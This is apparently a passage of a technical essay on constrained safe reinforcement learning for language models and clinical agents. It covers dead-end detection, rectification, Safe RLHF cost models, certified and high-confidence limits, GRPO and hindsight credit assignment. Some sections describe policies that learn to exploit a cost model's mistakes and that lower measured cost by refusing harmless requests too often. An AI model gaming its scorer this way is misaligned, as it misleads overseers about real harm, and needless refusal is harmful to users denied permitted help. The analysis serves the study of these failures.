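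The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Up to 48 hours before the end of their records, 2.7% of those who died had already entered what the paper calls unavoidable dead-end trajectories. The false positive rate was 0.2%. If both percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and about five who survived, so at least those five were not in a dead-end.

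At 24 hours before death, the method flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with 0.6% false positives among survivors. Most deaths came without a sustained warning, since only 13.9% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours.

Fatemi and colleagues also aligned the records of 151 patients at each patient's first flag. Values for survivors and non-survivors were similar before the flag and then diverged. The values had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given also scored worse than the five best-scoring options. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline.

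The records aren't enough to settle this, because doctors also give more vasopressors in response to a patient getting worse. The paper argues that survivors and non-survivors did not differ inherently, because their values were similar before the flag. But all of these patients had just crossed the same threshold, so their values were similar partly because of how the study selected them. Patients with similar scores can also differ in ways the records don't show.

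Another problem is that death, defined as the last recorded point for a patient who died, includes cases where doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually withdraw treatment in a certain state, that state will look like a dead-end in the data, even if some patients could have survived it. A network trained on those records could then encourage doctors to keep withdrawing treatment in that state. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method alone to deny treatment. They had not tested it on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

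### Dead-ends in a sentence

In 2023 Cao and colleagues applied the theory to toxic text, in a method they called rectification. Here the bad ending is a toxic finished text. Almost no unfinished sentence is strictly a dead-end, because even "I'm going to kill" can continue harmlessly with "some time before dinner". People also disagree about which texts are toxic. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end as a state from which a toxic ending follows with probability at least β.

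In one example, GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, had to continue a sentence about a cab driver who drives away yelling. Without rectification, it wrote a death threat with a toxicity score of 96.2%. When rectification began at the first token, the score was 2.6%. The score was 5.4% when rectification began after "I'm going to", and 44.1% when it began after "I'm going to kill". This is a single, selected example, but it illustrates how the options narrow and why a warning has to come before the offensive word.

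Rectification applies the same cap as before, π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a), to the language model's probabilities at every token. A second, smaller network supplies Q_D, and the language model doesn't change.

Training that network in the usual way fails because the vocabulary is so large. The target for each step would use the highest value among all possible next tokens, which corresponds to the lowest possible risk. But the data contain only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens that could follow any given text. The network's estimates for the rest aren't based on data, and some will be close to 0. If the tokens in the data all have values near −0.8 and one unseen token is estimated at 0, the maximum is 0 and the text looks harmless.

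Cao and colleagues use a SARSA-style update instead. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The target is

r + Q_D(s′, a′)

where a′ is the token that actually came next in the data. They clip the second term to lie between −1 and 0. The network no longer has to guess about unseen tokens, but it now learns something else: the risk if the text continues as texts in the data usually do. This is an ordinary cost critic with the sign reversed. It predicts whether abuse is likely, and can't tell whether abuse is avoidable.

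The cap remains valid in theory, because the risk under an actual policy is never below the lowest possible risk. But it may be stricter than necessary, as for the hospital that never uses its antidote.

A threshold ε makes the cap stricter still:

π(s, a) ≤ (1 + Q_D(s, a) − ε)/(1 − ε)

The method removes a token if 1 + Q_D is below ε. At ε = 0.3, it removes every token with an estimated risk above 0.70. The threshold matters because a large vocabulary creates the same problem as the hospital's two similar high doses. Without the threshold, ten tokens that each have a probability of 5% and a risk of 0.80 would all be below their caps of 20%, but together they would account for half of the choices. In the dose example, ε = 0.625 would lower the cap on the high dose to exactly 20%, meeting the budget, but the hospital would have to work backwards from the budget to find that value.

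### What rectification achieved

Cao and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. For each opening, the language model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more on the Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit.

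| Method on GPT-2 XL | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Self-debiasing, stronger setting | 58.7% | 11.5% |
| Filtering up to four attempts | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, with filtering | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Self-debiasing first tells the model to write something toxic, then lowers the probability of the tokens it favoured. Filtering generates up to four continuations and keeps the first one a classifier accepts, or the least toxic if it accepts none. This simple method did better than rectification at ε = 0.3, though it can require generating four times as much text. The methods also used different rules for sampling tokens, so some of the differences in their results may come from sampling rather than detoxification.

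Fluency fell only slightly at low thresholds. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 17.5 for the unmodified model, 17.6 at ε = 0.1 and 21.6 at ε = 0.3. The main results don't include a perplexity for ε = 0.4, the setting that produced the best-known figure, the fall from 83.2% to 18.5%. A threshold that is too high can also leave the model with no usable tokens.

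The same value network also worked on GPT-3, a much larger model, although it was trained on text from GPT-2 XL. On a set of especially difficult openings, the share of toxic texts fell from 53.8% to 4.9% at ε = 0.3. Threats fell much less, from 16.2% to 7.5%. Cao and colleagues suspect that the classifier used to produce the training signal had too few examples of threats, which made up only 0.3% of its training comments.

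The values are hard to interpret as probabilities. For each opening in the training data, the researchers generated ten continuations and kept only the least and the most toxic. Half of the kept continuations are abusive whether one or nine of the original ten were. The value network therefore assigns the same risk at the end of the opening in both cases, although an abusive continuation is nine times as likely in the second.

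Human judges compared rectification at ε = 0.3 with self-debiasing on 150 of the difficult openings. They found the rectified text less toxic in 26.6% of the comparisons, more toxic in 15.3% and equally toxic in 58.0%. Grammar and coherence were about equal. Perspective had rated 10.1% of the rectified texts and 29.5% of the self-debiased ones as toxic on the difficult openings. If those ratings were independent, only the rectified text would be toxic in about 7% of pairs, which is less than half as often as the judges found it more toxic. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges could also choose between two texts on the same side of Perspective's cut-off, but the advantage does look smaller in the human judgments than in Perspective's ratings.

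### When the toxicity score is wrong

A value function for abusive text cannot be better than the classifier that labels the endings. The classifier used in rectification correctly labeled 96.1% of held-out test comments, but human-written comments are easier to classify than text selected to get a low score.

*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh et al., 2021) studied this kind of selection with human writers, using a tool that highlights the words that raise a comment's toxicity score and suggests alternatives. The tool was very effective at helping people lower the score. But when people wrote for the classifier instead of following their own judgement, human raters could find the result more toxic than text edited without such help, since a comment can still be insulting after its wording becomes polite. Rectification also selects text by a learned score, so it may have the same weakness. A second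 automated scorer won't necessarily reveal it, especially since the scorer used to judge the results came from Jigsaw, as did the classifier's training data.

Classifiers also make some errors in a consistent direction. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that datasets too often label African-American English and mentions of minorities as toxic. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect misjudge it. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of minority groups with abuse.

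The study tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2. One of them, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the language model's internal state. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English (the study's term) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and another method, GeDi, raised that ratio to almost 400 at a high setting.

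Rectification was not among the four methods, but it learned from similar data. Looking ahead could even spread the bias to earlier words. If a classifier wrongly penalises sentences that mention Muslims, a value function trained on its labels will also penalise words that tend to lead to such a mention, so the language model would steer away from the subject before it came up. A cost budget wouldn't help, because the wrongly labelled sentences would count towards the cost.

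Many of the published results depend on the Perspective API. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for it at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. The service is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw will end it after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to test new methods with the live tool used for the 18.5% figure, which will make comparisons with older results less certain.

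Some newer detoxification methods don't look ahead. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how necessary and how sufficient each attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the text) is for toxic output. It then shifts the activity of the highest-scoring heads towards the pattern seen in non-toxic paraphrases. One version adapts the shift to similar examples, since a threat and a veiled slur may need different corrections. Another fine-tunes the selected heads. The paper reports up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than the methods it was compared with, while preserving fluency.

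This method avoids training a value network over a huge vocabulary, but it also loses the forecast of harm. The size of a shift in a head's activity can't be read as the probability of an abusive ending, so a developer can't compare it with a budget. Fine-tuning the language model with a cost model keeps an explicit measure of harm that a developer can limit.

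## How are cost models used to train language models?

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With a single score for everything, each person comparing replies has to decide alone how much danger is acceptable in a helpful answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and set a limit on harm. Several later methods each change one part of this method.

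### A cost model with a zero point

Seventy crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

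The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model, C, has to do more than rank replies, because a budget needs a scale with a fixed point. For a pair in which reply A is more harmful than reply B, the training loss is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a reply marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is small when A scores well above B. The other two are small when harmful replies score above 0 and safe replies score below 0.

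If reply A is harmful with a score of 2 and reply B is safe with a score of −1, the loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but raises the loss to 2.18, mainly because the safe reply now has a positive cost. Dai and colleagues trained a version on rankings alone, and it classified replies as safe or harmful with only 55.4% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the full cost model from the first round.

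### From a finished reply to a single token

The cost model scores only finished replies. To give each token its own advantage, PPO uses a cost critic, which predicts the final score from the text so far.

In one of the paper's examples, a model began by refusing to name an ideal murder weapon and then described several. Suppose a harmful reply has a cost of 8 and a safe one a cost of −4. With invented probabilities, an accurate critic might give these values:

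| Text so far | Chance of a harmful ending | Predicted cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.30 | −0.4 | |
| A refusal | 0.10 | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| A refusal, then "it would depend on" | 0.80 | 5.6 | +8.4 |
| The finished harmful reply | 1 | 8 | +2.4 |

Training would then discourage the words after the refusal and still encourage the refusal itself. The cost model alone can't make this distinction, since it gives the whole reply a single score of 8.

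The critic matters most in long replies, where standard settings give the final score almost no direct weight in the first token's advantage.

Dai and colleagues also subtract the drift penalty, βk, from the reward and add it to the cost, where k measures how much likelier the token has become than under the original model. They then divide the combined objective by 1 + λ:

[(R − βk) − λ(C + βk)]/(1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − βk

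The drift penalty therefore has the same strength at every λ. But the critic now predicts harm plus drift, so its output isn't directly comparable to the harm limit.

The multiplier depends on harm only. If J_C is the moving average of the cost model's scores minus the limit, the update is

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

With α = 0.01 and an excess of 2, λ rises from 1 to about 1.02, but from 0.1 it rises only to about 0.1002. This rule keeps λ positive, but after a long period within the limit, λ may be so small that it responds slowly to new harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also take images as input.

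### Three rounds of training

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful replies. In each round, they collected new replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

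The final model, Beaver-v3, improved on both measures. The Elo scores below come from pairwise comparisons, and a lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of them.

| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +245 | +364 |
| Harmlessness | +268 | +238 |

On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The team wrote or chose many of these prompts to provoke harm, so neither figure measures the rate of harmful replies in everyday use. Part of the drop came from the attack prompts and fresh labels, not from the constraint. One round of labeling took several weeks, and the team spent about $70,000 on annotation over the whole project.

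Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, to isolate the effect of the multiplier λ. Weights of 0.5 or less came at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more came at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than a λ that changed during training.

### Finding the weight without training

These results don't mean that no fixed weight would have worked. In the dose example, every mixture of doses scored the same at λ = 16, so no fixed weight could single out the one-in-five policy. The drift penalty breaks that tie. For a given λ, the best policy is

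π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc)/β)

where π_ref is the original model, r the reward of reply y to prompt x, and c its cost. Suppose the hospital's original policy gives each dose to half of the patients and β = 1. The high dose then has odds of exp(4 − 0.25λ), and a fixed λ of about 21.5 gives it to exactly one patient in five.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that uses this formula to find λ without changing the language model. LARA samples several replies to each prompt in a small set and reweights them by the exponential above. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates several replies and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

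With 20 replies per prompt, LARA gave these results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The reward lost to safety rises steeply near the end of the table, because the method can only choose among replies that the original model writes. Picking the best of 20 replies also differs from sampling from the formula, although the paper treats the two as equivalent. That difference may be why the average cost is about 0.13 below the limit in the middle rows.

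On 1,024 test prompts, this method was the best of those that leave the model unchanged, but fine-tuning with Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini was used as a second judge, its ratings barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scorers. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, which is plausible, but the finer effects of λ still lack independent confirmation.

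The same experiments support the distinction between a cost model and a cost critic. Some methods adjust the choice of each token during generation. ARGS scores unfinished replies with a model meant for finished ones. PARGS trains on unfinished replies but gives each one the label of the finished reply. CD-Q instead predicts the future score, and it did better than both.

### Learning from preferences directly

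Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exponential formula to skip reinforcement learning. If the best policy has that form, its probabilities imply a score for each reply of β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. Supervised learning can then make the preferred reply in each pair score higher. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, adapts DPO to safety by transforming the preference data before training.

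A primal-dual version would rank each pair by r − λc, train on those rankings, measure the cost of the new model's replies and adjust λ. This needs no critic, but it does need fresh replies, because the old pairs show which of two replies is worse but don't show how often the new model writes either one.

In LARA's evaluation, dedicated scorers rated the replies it selected from finished candidates as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. However, LARA has to generate many replies to every prompt to return one.

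### A penalty that stops at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

Here J_C is the average cost itself. For the hospital, any λ above 16 makes the one-in-five policy optimal. Below p = 0.2, the penalty is zero, so raising p only increases the benefit. Above p = 0.2, each unit of p adds 4 to the benefit and more than 4 to the penalty.

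According to the paper, the excess cost is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, λ has to be twice as large, because two policies' average rewards can differ by up to 2R_max. Even without that correction, the formula gives a λ of 1,000 to keep the hospital's excess cost to at most 0.01, although any λ above 16 is enough. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, not from R_max. The theorem also assumes an optimal policy, which training may not find. It therefore does not certify the trained models, despite the method's name, and the limit still applies to the average cost.

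They also changed the cost model to a classifier trained on 2,500 replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They argue that rankings can push a safe reply's cost above 0 just because it is slightly worse than other safe replies. They add that five replies give ten comparisons but only five safety labels.

This misdescribes the loss above, which includes both replies' labels in every comparison and so has twenty label terms for ten comparisons. If the highest-cost reply among several safe ones had a positive score, each of its label terms would push the score down with a gradient of magnitude greater than ½, while each comparison with another safe reply would push it up with a gradient of magnitude at most ½. The score that minimizes the loss therefore can't be above 0. A real network may still fail to fit the labels, and the experiments suggest that this one did.

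On 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's replies as safe, and a human expert judged 86 of those to be safe. The new classifier classified 786 as safe, and the expert agreed on 714. So the Safe RLHF cost model had rejected at least 628 safe replies. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rated the reply unsafe even though it advised calling a locksmith.

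These results are hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for their cost models. The two teams used different prompts and may also have turned scores into labels differently. Dai and colleagues also tried using a classifier's raw output as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. The quality of the labels may matter more than the choice between rankings and classification.

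### Learning to satisfy the scorer

A language model trained against a cost model also learns from the cost model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the cost model detects 95 of them. If training removes exactly those 95, the measured harm falls to zero while five harmful replies remain. If the undetected kind of harm earns a high reward, further training will make it more common.

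Dai and colleagues dealt with this by comparing models from different stages of training and choosing one that had improved but had not yet begun to exploit the scores. New labels in each round also exposed some of the errors. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful replies fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, possibly because the remaining harmful replies were harder to recognise, although the prompts had also changed.

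The tests of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* show why the final judge should be independent of the training signal. The classifier that had supplied that signal also judged the model's replies to 120 new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It rated 106 of them safe, against 22 for Safe RLHF. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, the new model's advantage was much smaller. They preferred it for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties.

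A language model can also lower its cost by refusing too often, because refusals usually receive a low cost. A cost model that penalizes words such as "dangerous" therefore trains the language model to avoid harmless subjects. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, checks for this by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. On replies from the two language models, the new classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to the human verdicts of 0.89 and 0.92. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

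A reply with a low cost can still be poor. When asked how to launder money through a business, the newer model replied that this was impossible because it is illegal. Pandit and colleagues count the reply as safe, but its explanation is false. Their labelling rule also treats any information that could help a criminal as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which could lead to needless refusals.

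### Testing the limit with high confidence

A model can also meet its limit on a sample of prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the trained model on prompts kept out of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian algorithm: the user chooses a probability δ, and the algorithm may return an unsafe model with at most that probability. If the test fails, it returns no model. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

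U = average + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the m scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution.

Suppose a developer allows at most 10% harmful replies, and people find 16 harmful ones among 200. The observed rate is 8%. With harmful replies counted as 1 and safe ones as 0, s is 0.272. For 95% confidence, t is 1.653, so

U = 0.08 + 1.653 × 0.272/√200 ≈ 0.112

The upper bound of 11.2% is above the limit, so the developer can't certify the model. With 200 replies, the model would pass if at most 14 were harmful. If the true rate is near 8%, the developer would need slightly more than 500 replies.

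This formula fails for rare harms. If none of the 200 replies is harmful, s and the upper bound are both 0, whereas an exact calculation gives a bound of about 1.5%. HC-RLHF can replace the formula with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but here that adds 8.7 percentage points to any observed rate, so the bound for 16 harmful replies would rise to 16.7%.

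The safety test also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps testing new models on the same test set. If ten unsafe models each have a 5% chance of passing and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. HC-RLHF aims to produce a model that passes the first time by training with a stricter limit, in which a multiple of the standard deviation is added to the average cost.

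Chittepu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama-3.2-3B more harmless than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and less harmless 29 times. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

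Safe RLHF exceeded the stricter limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met both, in a single trial each. As printed, the HC-RLHF algorithm compares the upper bound with 0 even when the limit is lower, so the guarantee holds for those limits only if the developer first subtracts the limit from each score.

A deeper problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, which don't fix a zero point. The model could give every safe reply a positive score, or every harmful reply a negative one, and still rank them perfectly. The guarantee covers the average of these scores and doesn't directly limit how many replies people would call harmful. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but jailbreakers have good reason to send different ones.

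### What an average lets through

A limit on average cost is weaker when costs can be negative, because very safe replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose nine replies are very safe, with a cost of −6 each, and the tenth is seriously harmful, with a cost of 20. The average is −3.4, which satisfies the limit of −3 from the later Beaver rounds. This can't happen in the dose example, because an uninjured patient has a cost of 0, which can't offset the cost of an injury.

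Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most 0, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on every reply. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the stricter definition, so a reply is safe only if its own cost is at most 0. A developer could also count each harmful reply as 1 and each safe one as 0, so that extra caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another. But this gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

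A later method, RAD, limits the whole distribution of costs rather than just their average. It still can't protect against harms too rare to appear in the data. If a model gives a disastrous reply once in 10,000 prompts, a test set of 4,000, the size used in one of the HC-RLHF experiments, would contain no such reply about 67% of the time.

### Training without a critic

Many developers now avoid training a critic at all. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage of reply i as

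A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Working without a critic saves memory and computation and avoids the critic's errors. But GRPO treats the whole reply as one action, so each token's advantage comes from the score of the whole sequence (*CARL*, 2026). In the murder-weapon example, the refusal and the dangerous details would receive the same penalty. HC-RLHF has the same limitation because it also scores whole replies, comparing two for each prompt.

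Adding a cost limit creates a problem of scale. Suppose four replies have rewards of 10, 10, 6 and 6 and costs of 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the developer computes r − λc first and then divides by the standard deviation, the two signals get these weights:

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1.94 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 1.98 |

Doubling λ from 16 to 32 hardly changes the weight on cost but halves the weight on reward. In a group where all replies have the same cost, the reward would keep its full weight of 0.50. The trade-off therefore varies unintentionally between prompts. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) identified this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and standardised each signal before combining them. They report that this method stayed closer to the limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical task, with equal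 or better task performance.

Separate standardisation removes information about the size of the harm. If one reply in a group of eight is harmful and the others have no cost, its standardised cost is 2.65, whether the original cost was 1 or 100. A mild insult and a dangerous instruction then have the same effect on the policy update. The size can still affect λ if the developer updates λ from the original costs. If all eight replies are equally harmful, their cost advantages are all 0, so the update does not discourage that harm on the prompts where it always occurs.

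### Conversations and agents

Safe RLHF limits the cost of single replies, and Dai and colleagues list conversations of several turns as future work. The difference matters because a longer conversation has more chances to include a harmful reply. If 1% of replies are harmful, independently of each other, about 18% of conversations with twenty replies contain at least one harmful reply. To keep that share to 1% or less, a developer would have to reduce the rate per reply to about 0.05%.

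Some harm exists only in the conversation as a whole. A user can ask for a dangerous procedure one innocent-looking step at a time, and the cost model may score every reply as safe. To detect this harm, the cost model has to score the entire conversation. A cost critic could then predict that score after each turn, but the delay before the penalty grows from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and much of what happens in between depends on the user.

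Language models that act as agents have the same difficulty. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent made a backup ten steps earlier. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies Girgis and de Schaetzen's method to language-model agents that make clinical decisions. It sets separate limits on safety and on the cost of diagnosis, each with its own multiplier, and removes inadmissible actions before the agent chooses. The paper states that this does not guarantee safety, so it reports the safety levels the agents reached.

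*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method to train robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Training takes place in a learned simulator, and the budget applies to an estimated cost, so an error in the estimate can hide a violation.

Without a critic, these methods compare complete runs. If a clinical agent makes nineteen sound decisions and writes one harmful prescription, all twenty actions receive the same cost advantage. Over many runs, the sound decisions also appear in safe runs, so their penalties tend to cancel out. But when each run is longer, these methods need more runs to identify the harmful decision.

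## Which earlier decision caused a late penalty?

Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later outcome. Comparing complete runs, as with the clinical agent, is a slow way to do this. Hindsight methods start from the outcome and estimate which decisions made it more likely.

### Why recency is a poor guide to blame

Suppose that half of the patients in the dose example, chosen at random, also get a harmless vitamin at step 4. One of these patients had the high dose and suffers toxicity at step 5. With the standard advantage-estimation settings (γ = 0.99 and a mixing setting of 0.95), the toxicity counts against the vitamin with a weight of 0.94 and against the dose with a weight of 0.74, only because the vitamin came later.

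The blame on the vitamin eventually cancels out, because patients without it suffer toxicity just as often, but until then it adds noise. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) accept that time is a reasonable proxy for causation, but argue that an agent can learn a better one. They also point out that the usual estimate of an action's value uses only runs that contain the action, so an injury after the low dose does not affect the estimate for the high dose.

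### Blame by Bayes' rule

Their alternative uses the hindsight distribution, h(a | s, y). This is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that outcome y followed. Bayes' rule links it to the policy:

h(a | s, y) = π(a | s) × P(y | s, a)/P(y | s)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

h(a | s, y)/π(a | s) = P(y | s, a)/P(y | s)

The ratio on the left is how often the agent took the action in runs with this outcome, divided by how often it takes the action in general. This measures blame because it equals the right side, which is the factor by which the action changes the probability of the outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference.

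Under the one-in-five policy, about 100 of every 1,000 patients suffer toxicity, 60 after the high dose and 40 after the low dose.

| Dose | Share of all patients (π) | Share of injured patients (h) | h/π | h/π × 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column multiplies each ratio by the overall toxicity rate and recovers Q_C for both doses. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove the general version for rewards. Written for costs, it is

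Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[γ(h₁/π)c₁ + γ²(h₂/π)c₂ + …]

where hₖ is the hindsight probability of a, given the state reached at step k. The average runs over everything the policy does from s, whatever its first action was. Every injured patient therefore updates the estimates for both doses.

In the advantage, each later cost has a weight equal to the ratio minus 1, so costs unrelated to the action have a weight of 0. The vitamin has a ratio of 1, so it gets no blame. The unrelated costs that made whole-trajectory estimates so noisy over long delays would also get a weight of 0 if the agent knew the right ratios.

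In practice, the method has to learn these probabilities by training a network to predict which action the agent took, given a state and a later outcome. With two doses and one outcome, the network only rearranges counts the hospital already has. It helps more in large problems, where it can apply what it learned from one kind of case to another. It can't help with a harm that has never occurred, because it has no examples of that outcome to learn from.

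Small errors in h also matter most for rare actions. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 1 and the estimated risk by 0.10, which is the hospital's whole budget. Safe training makes harmful actions rare, so their ratios become harder to estimate as the policy improves.

The description of the outcome must not be too detailed either. The Markov property requires the patient's state to include the dose, but if the network receives a final state that includes the dose, it assigns probability 1 to the dose the patient had. For an injured high-dose patient, the ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5 for the high dose and 0 for the low one. The average is still right (60 × 5/1,000 = 0.30), but each patient again updates only the dose they received, which removes the advantage of hindsight. Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), a method from 2023, addresses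 this problem. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, describe COCOA as measuring an action's contribution to the reward itself, or to a description of the outcome that keeps only what matters for the reward. For the hospital, that description would be "toxicity" or "no toxicity".

### A blame score for each run

Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that looks back from the total for the whole run. With Z as the total cost, the action taken gets the score

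(1 − π/h) × Z

An injured high-dose patient scores 1 − 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.67, an injured low-dose patient scores 1 − 0.8/0.4 = −1, and uninjured patients score 0. Averaging over all patients on each dose gives 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20 for the high dose and 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 for the low dose, the same cost advantages as before.

Although the patient was injured on the low dose, the hindsight score of −1 immediately and correctly encourages that dose, because toxicity is less likely after it than under the policy as a whole. An ordinary baseline would give the same patient a score of 1 − 0.10 = +0.90 and discourage the low dose, and the agent would then need many uninjured patients to correct the mistake.

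However, the theorem behind this version assumes that every action can produce every possible total. Suppose the hospital adds the option of no treatment, which can't cause drug toxicity. Untreated patients always have Z = 0, so their score is always 0. If the policy's average cost is 0.08, the true cost advantage of no treatment is −0.08, so the score leaves out its entire safety benefit. The version based on later states doesn't have this problem.

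The ratio measures a causal effect here because the agent chose the dose at random. It can be misleading if doctors chose the dose for reasons missing from the log. Even with random doses, it describes groups, not individuals. About 10 of the 200 high-dose patients would have suffered toxicity on the low dose too. If the high dose never protects anyone, those 10 are among the 60 who suffered toxicity, but the hospital can't use the ratio to identify them.

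### Separating a bad decision from bad luck

Learning later how much luck affected a result can help narrow down which decision caused it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes. Before the game, Alice didn't know how good Megan was, so she would have expected to win half the time. Once she knows, she can compare the result with what usually happens when Megan is on the team.

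In the hospital, the luck might be an infection at step 3 that strikes one patient in ten, whatever their dose. Suppose the risks of toxicity are as follows:

| | High dose | Low dose | Average under the one-in-five policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
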